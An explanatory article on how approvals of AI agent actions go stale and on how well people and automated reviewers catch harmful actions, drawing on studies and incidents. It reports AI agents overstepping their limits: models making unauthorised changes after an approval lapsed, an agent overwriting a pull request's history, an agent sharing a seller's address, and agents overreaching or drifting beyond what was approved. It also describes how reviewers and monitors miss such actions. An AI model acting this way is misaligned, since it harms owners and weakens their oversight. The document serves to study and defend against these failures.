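Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks that a condition is true, but the condition changes before the program acts on it. The gap between checking and acting may be a few thousandths of a second in ordinary software, but it can be hours with an agent, because a model has to prepare the action and a person has to answer the request.

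The facts can start to go out of date as soon as the agent looks them up, which can be well before the approval. If the agent reads the price at 2:50, the seller approves at 3:05 and the email goes out at 3:30, the price is 40 minutes old when the customer receives it. Software that counts from the approval would treat it as only 25 minutes old.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of three agent products had disclosed and fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something had changed, such as the contents of a script the user had approved running. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is in other products.

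Developers can't assume that their framework checks whether an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval layer and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, both run an approved call without rereading the approval or the facts behind it. In tests of LangChain's layer, the owner of a record changed something between the request and its execution, and the software applied all 28 of the resulting writes without valid authority. The model couldn't prevent this because the software didn't consult it again before running the call.

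Models also miss many lapsed approvals that they could have noticed. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions told each model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Each model had 36 runs in which the approval or one of its conditions lapsed partway through. When the models got no notice of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived with the result of the previous step, GPT-5.6 Sol made the change in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the models had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol made the change in only two runs, but Sonnet 5.5 made it in 22, having looked up the status after the lapse in only 12 of its 36 runs.

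It therefore makes sense to tell the agent about a change as soon as the software detects one, so the agent can stop or replan early. But the seller could withdraw the approval after the model's last step, and then only the software that carries out the action can catch the withdrawal.

### What to check just before the action

In the UT Austin lecture, Witchel lists the facts about a make-up quiz that a program must confirm again at "the last responsible moment". The questions must be the ones the teacher saw, the recipient must be the same student, and the quiz must still be unattempted and unpublished. These facts are preconditions, which must still be true for the approval to hold. For the chair quote, the preconditions might be that the price is $180, the customer's enquiry is open, and the seller has not withdrawn the approval.

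The software can reread each value, or it can compare version numbers. Suppose the version number of this chair's price record rises by one with every edit. If the record is at version 12 when the seller approves and at version 13 when the email is due to go out, somebody has edited it since the approval.

The two methods give different answers if the price rises to $195 and then returns to $180. The values match, but the version has gone from 12 to 14. Bhadane and colleagues treat the old approval as permanently invalid. That makes sense for a permission that was withdrawn and later restored, because whoever restored it may not have meant to revive every waiting action. For a chair price it seems too strict, and comparing the values would probably be enough.

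A version number tracks changes only to its own record. If the seller withdraws approval of the quote without changing the price, the price record stays at version 12 and the comparison passes. The software therefore also has to check the approval's own status and whether the approver still has authority. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment at 4 p.m. that is due to run at 6, but leaves the company at 5. The approval was valid when given, but the money hasn't moved yet, so it is easy to ask the bookkeeper's successor.

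A log entry showing that someone approved an action is not enough to check whether the approval still holds. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that records only that Alice approved. It doesn't identify the version she saw or the policy in force at the time, so the software has nothing to compare with the current version and policy.

Even with full records, separate checks can pass when no single approval is valid. Santos-Grueiro describes a case like this one:

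1. The seller approves a change to an order at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the order, which becomes version 8.
3. The warehouse manager approves the same change at version 8, then withdraws that approval.

If the code looks first for an approval that nobody has withdrawn and then for an approval of the current version, it finds the seller's and then the manager's. Both checks pass, although the seller approved an earlier version of the order and the manager's approval is no longer in force. The code has to find one approval that passes every check. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this mistake only in constructed cases, but it would be easy to make.

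The developer also has to choose which facts the software should check. If it compares the whole price list, a new price for stools will block a quote for chairs. Bhadane and colleagues built five test cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. Software that tracked everything made 74 repeat decisions and needlessly cancelled five approvals, while software that tracked only the relevant facts did neither.

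However, the researchers had listed the relevant facts themselves. A real developer might forget that the quote depends on the delivery zone, and the software would then send the quote even if the zone had changed. For an expensive or irreversible action, it is safer to include a fact that might be relevant, even if this leads to some needless requests for approval.

An agent's own actions can also make its approvals stale. In one of Santos-Grueiro's cases, the models sent two approved changes to the same record together. The first change raised the record's version number, so the protected software refused the second. The developer can avoid some of these refusals by tracking each field separately, so that a new delivery address doesn't invalidate an approved change of quantity.

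### Making the check and the action one step

Suppose the seller's software checks the price at 3:30:00 and sends the email at 3:30:02. Somebody could still change the price at 3:30:01. Checking again later would shorten the gap but not close it. A reply in *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a discussion on a forum for Temporal's users, also objects that checking in a separate step only moves the gap.

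To close the gap, the software has to make the check and the action indivisible, or atomic, so that no other change can come between them. If the price, the approval and the queue of outgoing emails are all in one database, the software can do this with a lock:

1. Lock the price and the approval so that nobody else can change them.
2. Check both.
3. If both checks pass, mark the approval as used and add the email to the queue.
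4. Release the lock.

If the seller tries to withdraw the approval during these steps, the withdrawal waits until the lock is released. By then the email is in the queue, so a withdrawal should also remove any email that hasn't been sent yet, though it can't recall one that has.

Santos-Grueiro tested several kinds of check on a ticket system whose approvals were stored in a separate service. The ticket itself never changed, only the approval:

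| What the software does | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | Makes the change | Makes the change |
| Compares only the ticket's version | Makes the change | Makes the change |
| Rereads the approval, then acts | Stops | Makes the change |
| Ties the check to the action | Stops | Stops |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs. Since one lock can't cover two separate services, the last method uses a short-lived pass. The approval service confirms that the approval is still valid and issues a pass for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The ticket service then checks the pass and uses it up in the same operation that makes the change.

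This limits the gap but doesn't remove it. If somebody withdraws the approval after the service has issued the pass, the pass still works until it expires. But the pass can expire very quickly. With the two services on separate cloud machines, almost 97% of changes to separate records succeeded when passes lasted a tenth of a second, and practically all succeeded when they lasted three tenths.

Developers can also combine an agent's tools. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look for pairs of tools in which one checks something and the other relies on the result, and replace each pair with a single tool that does both. The seller's agent, for example, could have one tool that looks up the price and sends the quote, with no model step in between. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining tools, rewriting prompts and monitoring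 together cut the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

### What to do when something has changed

Witchel's rule is to stop and prepare a new request, and never to stretch the old approval. If the price of a chair has risen to $195, the software should:

1. hold the email and mark the old approval as invalid,
2. have the agent draft a new quote for $7,800 without sending it,
3. show the seller the new quote, with the old and new prices side by side, and
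4. if the seller approves, run all the checks again before sending.

The agent makes a new request instead of correcting the total and sending the email straight away, because the seller may prefer to honour the old price for a good customer. The checks in step 4 are necessary because the new request may also have waited for hours. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that repeats all its checks on every approved action, in case permissions changed during the wait.

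Stopping doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it reserved 40 chairs in the warehouse before it drafted the quote, the reservation stays until somebody releases it. The developer should decide in advance whether the software releases the chairs or asks the seller, because a general check on approvals can't determine which is right.

Checking approvals more often also sends more actions to people for review. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, including 15 in which an approval became invalid after it was given. Software that checked only once caught none of the 15, while software that checked again after every relevant change caught them all. It held 14 of the actions in time, but the other was already under way and needed a remedy afterwards. With the repeated checks, the share of proposed actions that went to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%.

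The researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared their design with one that never rechecks, so the 15 to 0 result was almost guaranteed. The increase in requests is more informative, although a real business would probably see fewer approvals go stale. In one of the 42 cases, the software requested approval again only because an amount had changed, even though it was still within the approver's limit. An approver can avoid such requests by approving a range. If the seller approves the quote at any price up to $185 per chair, a rise to $182 doesn't need a new decision, though the email must contain the new total.

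### Estimating how long an approval will last

A fixed expiry gives every approval the same lifetime, although some facts change much faster than others. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) tried to estimate a separate lifetime for each approval. It used five simulations of self-adjusting systems, including a network of wireless devices, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, and a program that assigns jobs to servers.

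Researchers used a fixed set of rules to judge whether each action a system proposed was acceptable, then applied the same rules to the same action at later steps in the recorded simulation. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases for the job program and 48.4% for the wireless network. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. A step also represents a different amount of time in each simulation.

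Whether a verdict changed depended on the setting as well as the approval's age. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the wireless network, it was already about 48% after one step and hardly changed after that, so expiring approvals after one step would have been little better than expiring them after eight.

Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate the lifetime from the state of the system:

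**lifetime = safety margin ÷ recent volatility**

The safety margin is the distance between the current value and the limit at which the action stops being acceptable. Recent volatility is the average size of the value's latest changes. In the wireless network, an action was acceptable only while the network lost no more than 10% of its data packets, or 0.10. Suppose the loss is now 0.06 and has recently moved by about 0.005 per step. The margin is 0.04, so the estimated lifetime is

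0.04 ÷ 0.005 = 8 steps.

If the action would take place after nine steps, the software uses a fallback instead. Volatility is a weighted average, with one tenth of the weight on the newest change and nine tenths on the previous average. If the loss jumps from 0.06 to 0.09, volatility rises to 0.0075, the margin shrinks to 0.01, and a new approval would last only one step. The method also sets a maximum lifetime, because an approval could otherwise last almost forever when the value hasn't moved lately.

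The method cut the share of initially correct approvals that had become wrong after eight steps from between 3.4% and 24.7%, depending on the simulation, to between 0% and 1.8%. A rule that blocked nearly everything could also achieve low rates, so the researchers measured how well the wireless network performed. Its average score was −960 both with the method and with no freshness check, while a fixed age limit on approvals lowered it to −1,200. They made this comparison in only one of the five simulations.

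Fixed rules, not people, gave these approvals and also judged whether they had expired, so the experiment isolates the effect of time but doesn't include an approver's mistakes. In a separate test on the wireless network, four language models acted as approvers, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those actions may have been unacceptable from the start.

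The estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. If interference pushed the loss from 0.06 to 0.12 in a single step, the approval would be wrong immediately, even though it was estimated to hold for seven more steps.

The formula could still help the chair seller choose an expiry. Say the $180 price makes sense only while the wood for a chair costs less than $60. If the wood now costs $56 and its price has moved by about 50 cents a day, the estimate is eight days. A supplier's new price list could push the cost above $60 overnight, so the software would still have to check the cost before sending the quote. The formula doesn't help with facts that are either true or false, such as whether a customer has cancelled.

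### Web pages that change before the click

Agents that use a browser can face this problem within seconds. After the agent looks at a page, the model takes perhaps ten seconds to choose an action, and the page can change before the agent clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes website, where an advertisement that loads late can cover the place where the agent was about to click.

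One study tested ten open-source agents on nine custom-built pages and five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways: the layout moved, a value such as a price changed, or something expired, such as a login code. Every agent failed when values changed or something expired. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked.

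Three agents handled the moving layouts because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, so they either click the right one or find that it is gone. Agents that click on a screen position click whatever is there now. Selecting by identity didn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button was still the right button.

The researchers' defence uses two existing browser features that record changes to a page's content and to the size of its elements. The recording starts when the agent looks at the page. Just before the agent clicks, the software checks the record. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead; otherwise, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

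They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 cases, but it never did so with the check in place. Instructing the agent to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, since it still chose its action from an old view of the page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each action and cut the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds.

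All 14 cases contained a change that mattered, so software that cancelled every click would also have scored perfectly. Adverts and counters on ordinary websites refresh all the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check will sometimes stop for harmless updates, but they don't report how often. If it stopped the agent on every page with a rotating advert, people would soon turn it off.

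A page can still change in the remaining 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, and this gap can't be removed from outside the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent submit a click with a precondition, such as "click 'buy' only if the price is still $500". The browser would check and click in one step, or report that the page had changed. Until browsers offer this, an agent that makes purchases is safer using a shop's own ordering service, if the service can refuse an order whose price has changed.

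### Earlier consent applied to a new action

Software can detect that a price has changed, but it is harder to decide whether something the owner said earlier covers an action that nobody described at the time. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer in its coding agent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

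In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but mistook something earlier in the session for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent then took the drastic step of overwriting the change's history on the server, and the reviewer treated the request as permission. In other cases the user had approved a similar action before, but Anthropic says that a single approval does not establish a pattern.

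Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it harmed. It has since strengthened the reviewer, but its August 2026 announcement includes no new result for the 52 actions. The announcement does describe a case the reviewer got right, in which someone had asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent was about to grant full administrative control. The request set a clear limit that the reviewer could check the action against.

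Clear limits also seem to help the agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The agent never exceeded its task when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was missing. The researchers see this mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because an agent may just be matching its actions to the wording of the statement. For an owner, the practical lesson is that "tidy up the customer list, but don't delete anyone" is a better instruction than "tidy up the customer list".

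Compaction, which Summer Yue blamed for her agent's deletions, can also erase a limit that the owner mentions only in conversation. Anthropic warns that its reviewer can lose an instruction such as "don't push until I review" this way, so important limits belong in the permission settings.

Agents can also apply standing permissions more broadly than owners intended, sometimes because the owner misjudged what the permission covered. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, used Meta's Muse agent to sell a keyboard in September 2026. The agent accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said Muse had not broken its privacy controls and that it would make the prompt clearer.

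An agent can also drift beyond what was approved through a series of small steps. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes drift in the data an agent uses, the tools it calls, the people and systems it affects, and how long its effects last. Suppose the chair seller approves sending one quote to one customer. The agent might read the customer's payment history to improve the wording, copy in the customer's finance director, and schedule a reminder for every Monday. Each step is arguably part of making the sale, but the seller approved none of them. A reviewer that compares each step only with the one before it could allow all three, so it has to compare each step with the original approval.

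Bindschaedler and colleagues have a stricter rule for reusing an earlier decision. The policy must be the same version, the relevant details must match exactly after the software has put them in a standard format, and the earlier approver must still have the necessary authority. If all three conditions hold, the software writes a new approval record for the new action and links it to the original decision. Otherwise, the request goes to a person. Under this rule, the seller's approval of a quote for 40 chairs could not be reused as permission for a weekly reminder. The rule would save little work in a business where every quote is different, but an owner who wants to approve a whole class of actions can still do so explicitly.

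## How well people catch harmful actions

When an approval has gone stale, the software stops and asks a person again. This makes the agent safer only if the person notices what is wrong with the request. Most of the examples so far used an invented catch rate. In August 2026 Anthropic published a measured catch rate for coding agents, which was far lower than most owners would hope.

### One dangerous command in each session

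Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

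The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
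| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people too. Having a tester check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. But a person checking only those commands would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully than these testers did.

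Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. In the earlier example of a supplier payment, asking cost $2 and a perfect approver would have prevented an average loss of $20. At a catch rate of 17%, asking prevents $3.40 of losses on average, so it is worth the cost. At 5%, it prevents only $1, which is less than the cost of asking.

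This fall illustrates approval fatigue, although it may have a second cause. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click through quickly and would have missed the command at any point. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also exploit the approver's limited attention.

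### How far the result applies

With this many testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Owners may behave differently from testers, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

The testers had no stake in the code. A chair seller who approves the deletion of the customer database loses it, so owners probably check more carefully than the testers did. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was watching, and the command was clearly dangerous. Many harmful requests look ordinary, like a quote for $720 that should have been $7,200, and people may catch even fewer of those.

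The experiment also covered only one kind of work. Judging a command takes technical knowledge, and a wrong command can look much like a right one. The seller, who has known some customers for years, might immediately spot a strange email to one of them. The 13.6% catch rate therefore may not hold for emails or payments.

A catch rate also doesn't measure how often a reviewer blocks safe commands, so a program that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the program blocked in the experiment.

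Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells the coding agent, built the automated reviewer, commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. An independent replication with different commands would be very useful. Still, the gap is very wide. If real owners caught three times as large a share of harmful actions as these testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of the reviewer's 89%.

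Willison (2026), who has no stake in the product, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which avoids relying on either kind of reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automated reviewer. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

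These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, the manual sessions contain more high-stakes work and would look worse even if people and the program reviewed equally well.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them do so by reflex. Many probably do, but a careful user could have the same approval rate.

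Suppose the chair seller's agent makes 1,000 requests, and two of them are harmful. A careful approver refuses those two and another 28 for reasons unrelated to harm, such as clumsy wording. A careless approver refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless approver has about a 6% chance of catching at least one of the harmful ones.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026. The rise to 97% could mean that people were paying less attention, or that newer models were proposing fewer actions worth refusing.

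According to Anthropic's August announcement, 62% of users had at some point either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Among active command-line users, 43% had written rules that let a programming language such as Python run without asking, which in practice permits almost any command. These users had made a general decision about prompts, and many of their agents' actions no longer had a human approver.

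*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, so at least six cases involved both. For example, one agent asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but the harmful part was inside the script, so even a fully attentive user couldn't have found it in the prompt. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

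Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a stable preference. If the seller approves 40 supplier payments in a row at the end of a long day, the software learns very little about which payments the seller wants.

### When people approve more than they asked for

Anthropic's testers judged plainly dangerous commands. An agent can also overreach, which means doing something that looks useful but that nobody asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people without a software background catch overreach.

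The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every request described the action in plain language, with the amount, data or recipient involved. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, including questionnaires before and after, and the permission decisions took only about two of those minutes.

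Participants used one of three designs. Some approved or refused every action. Others saw only the actions that a screening model had not already allowed. The rest first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
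| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the screening model is less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

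The rules failed mostly because they left so many decisions to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The others couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable not to rule those actions out.

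It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Those who chose "never" didn't see the request, so the people who did see it may have been more willing to approve it from the start. That can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who wrote rules felt they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this.

The screening model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of them. A good automated reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a safe result if a person can approve the actions it flags. For the same reason, an owner can conclude less from Anthropic's 89% figure. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user to permit the action, and the experiment did not measure how users respond to those requests.

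Actions that overreach aren't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which between 84% and 100% of participants approved, depending on the design. Many may have welcomed the call. Without it, approval falls to 32% for people who saw every action, 40% with the screening model and 61% with rules. The designs stay in the same order, and much of what remains, such as reading somebody's bank transactions, is harder to explain as something participants welcomed.

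Even the best group blocked only about 60% of overreaching requests, on a task too short for fatigue to build up. That is still more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Plain language may have helped. Frequent overreach may have helped too, since seven of the 18 requests overreached, while participants in Anthropic's study had one dangerous command to find in a whole session. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

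Yan's study is limited because the money and data were imaginary, and because Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone instead of assigning them at random. The gap was slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least, so a company can't use employees' confidence to judge whether its approval step works.

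### Bias, awareness and skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the harm outlasts the fatigue of a single session, which might pass after a night's sleep. They describe three effects, each of which would make a chair seller worse at approving quotes.

Automation bias makes the seller accept a quote because the agent produced it, even when the total looks odd. A seller who loses situation awareness no longer knows enough about what is happening in the business to judge a quote. For example, someone who stopped talking to customers in spring may not know that a big one is unhappy. Loss of skill develops even more slowly. After two years of approving quotes, the seller may not be able to price an unusual order without help.

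Only some of the evidence for these effects comes from AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues collected most of it, and Salerno and colleagues cite the study of students.

| Effect | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Developers trust an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests | People take a chatbot's fluent style or its citations as signs of accuracy |
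| Loss of situation awareness | Developers grow distant from the code they have to review | People who have been passively watching an automated system do worse when they have to take over |
| Loss of skill | Students using coding agents completed more of a task at first but understood the code less well | People writing essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity in the brain |

The column on agents contains little evidence. Its first two entries come from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers, which can show that something happens but not how often. The students were still acquiring the skill, so they had not lost it. The brain measurements are even less relevant to approving an agent's actions, because weaker connectivity while writing an essay doesn't establish that somebody would miss a wrong payment.

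*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) provides stronger evidence on automation bias than Mitchell and colleagues had when they wrote their paper. In the study, 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The work involved four judgement calls, each with two defensible answers. For each call, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

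Participants chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. Among those who had already taken a side, the agent's preference strongly affected whether they switched. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own work than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

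Both answers were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent did not make a mistake or miss a harmful action. An analyst who saw little difference between the two methods had no strong reason to disagree with the agent. Still, the trial shows that an expert's approval may involve less independent judgement than it appears to, even when the expert is sincere. If the chair seller asks the agent to choose between two timber suppliers and then approves its choice, the company should not count the choice and the approval as two separate opinions.

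Reviewers may give AI-written code extra scrutiny or neglect it, depending on the setting. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, though they didn't review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite a study of open-source projects in which code changes written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than changes written by people alone.

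Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, and neither Anthropic nor Yan followed the same approvers for months, so owners could get better at catching harmful actions with practice, or much worse.

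### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an approval step can itself do harm if approvers miss most harmful actions. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms that governments use, for instance to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

He argues first, on empirical grounds, that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. He then argues that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt. When critics call an algorithm unreliable or unfair, the agency that wants to use it can answer that a person makes the final decision. That person corrects few of the errors, but the agency no longer has to fix the algorithm or defend its use.

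A company could use an approval step the same way. Suppose the chair company buys an agent that gets one quote in 20 wrong, and the supplier tells the seller not to worry because a person approves every email. If the seller catches 14% of these errors, about 43 in every 1,000 emails still go out with a wrong quote. Without the approval step, the seller might have asked why the agent was wrong so often.

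Green wrote about governments making decisions about citizens. The argument is weaker when the approver bears the loss, since a seller who keeps sending wrong prices will notice the missing money. It is stronger when someone else bears the loss, as when an employee approves an agent's decisions about job applicants who never learn how the company chose.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

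One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought this meant the valve was shut. An approval request that contains only "Send the quote?" puts a seller in a similar position, since it doesn't show that the price in the quote is wrong.

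Approval records can make this problem worse. Checking authority requires a record of who approved an action and when, but after a bad payment that record is also evidence against one person. It probably won't show that the request was the sixtieth that day, or that the payee's name was below the edge of the screen. An investigator who has only the record will identify the approver long before identifying the person who designed the screen.

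Elish is concerned with blame that exceeds the control a person really had. Her argument still allows that operators can be to blame. A bookkeeper who reads a clear request to pay the wrong company, has time to check it and approves it anyway shares the responsibility.

### The case for well-designed oversight

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this evidence but interpret it differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power to change the outcome, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that suit the role. On this view, a low catch rate is a reason to ask which condition was missing.

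Anthropic's testers could refuse actions, but they had little reason to care about the code and may have had little attention left after 50 prompts. Participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action had better access to the facts, because each request was in plain language, and they did better at catching harmful actions. The comparison is loose, but the two results at least show that no single human catch rate applies everywhere.

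Mitchell and colleagues also defend human oversight, despite their bleak account of what it does to people. They argue that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because agents exist to handle situations that nobody scripted, so somebody has to assess the work as it happens. They expect better explanations and logs to help only partly, since people rarely read them in depth and a confident explanation can mislead. They propose supporting the overseer through the design of the software and the way an organisation assigns and schedules the work.

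They also reject the view that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on tired people's approvals could encourage more careless approval. That risk doesn't show that people must keep approving individual actions, since an automated reviewer might do this better, as one did in Anthropic's experiment.

Besides checking for errors, approvers decide whether they want the action. In Yan's study, the assistant proposed adding $12 of travel insurance. A model could tell that nobody had asked for it, but only the traveller could decide whether it was worth $12. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care about whether an action matches what they wanted, as well as whether the agent is allowed to take it. A chair seller who is bad at spotting errors can still be the right person to decide whether to offer an old customer a discount.

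This reply works for choices that belong to the owner, but not for an approval step meant to catch a dangerous command among 50 safe ones. For that purpose, Green's proposal is more demanding than keeping or removing the person. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

If a supplier cites human approval as a reason to trust its agent, even a small company should ask what share of harmful requests people caught in work like the company's own, and how many requests those people had already answered that day.

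## Turning a correction into a lasting rule

Suppose the chair seller's agent submits 30 quotes a month for approval, and none of the quotes has an expiry date, so customers can't tell how long the price holds. A seller who catches 60% of these omissions, about the best rate in Yan's study, still approves 12 incomplete quotes a month. If the agent learned from the first correction, the seller would have few omissions left to catch.

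Agents often don't learn from a correction. A new session normally starts without the text of the last one, so the correction is lost. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a security analyst who has to give an agent the same corrections every day. Saving the conversation helps, but a model can have a correction in its context and still not follow it. In one of the paper's tests, agents that had the whole earlier conversation complied only 69% of the time, partly because some scenarios depended on lessons that nobody had stated.

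### Four ways to keep a correction

| Method | What happens to the correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | It stays in the conversation | It disappears when the session ends, or earlier if a summary omits it |
| Stored memory | The software saves it as text and supplies it later | The model may not receive it, or may not follow it |
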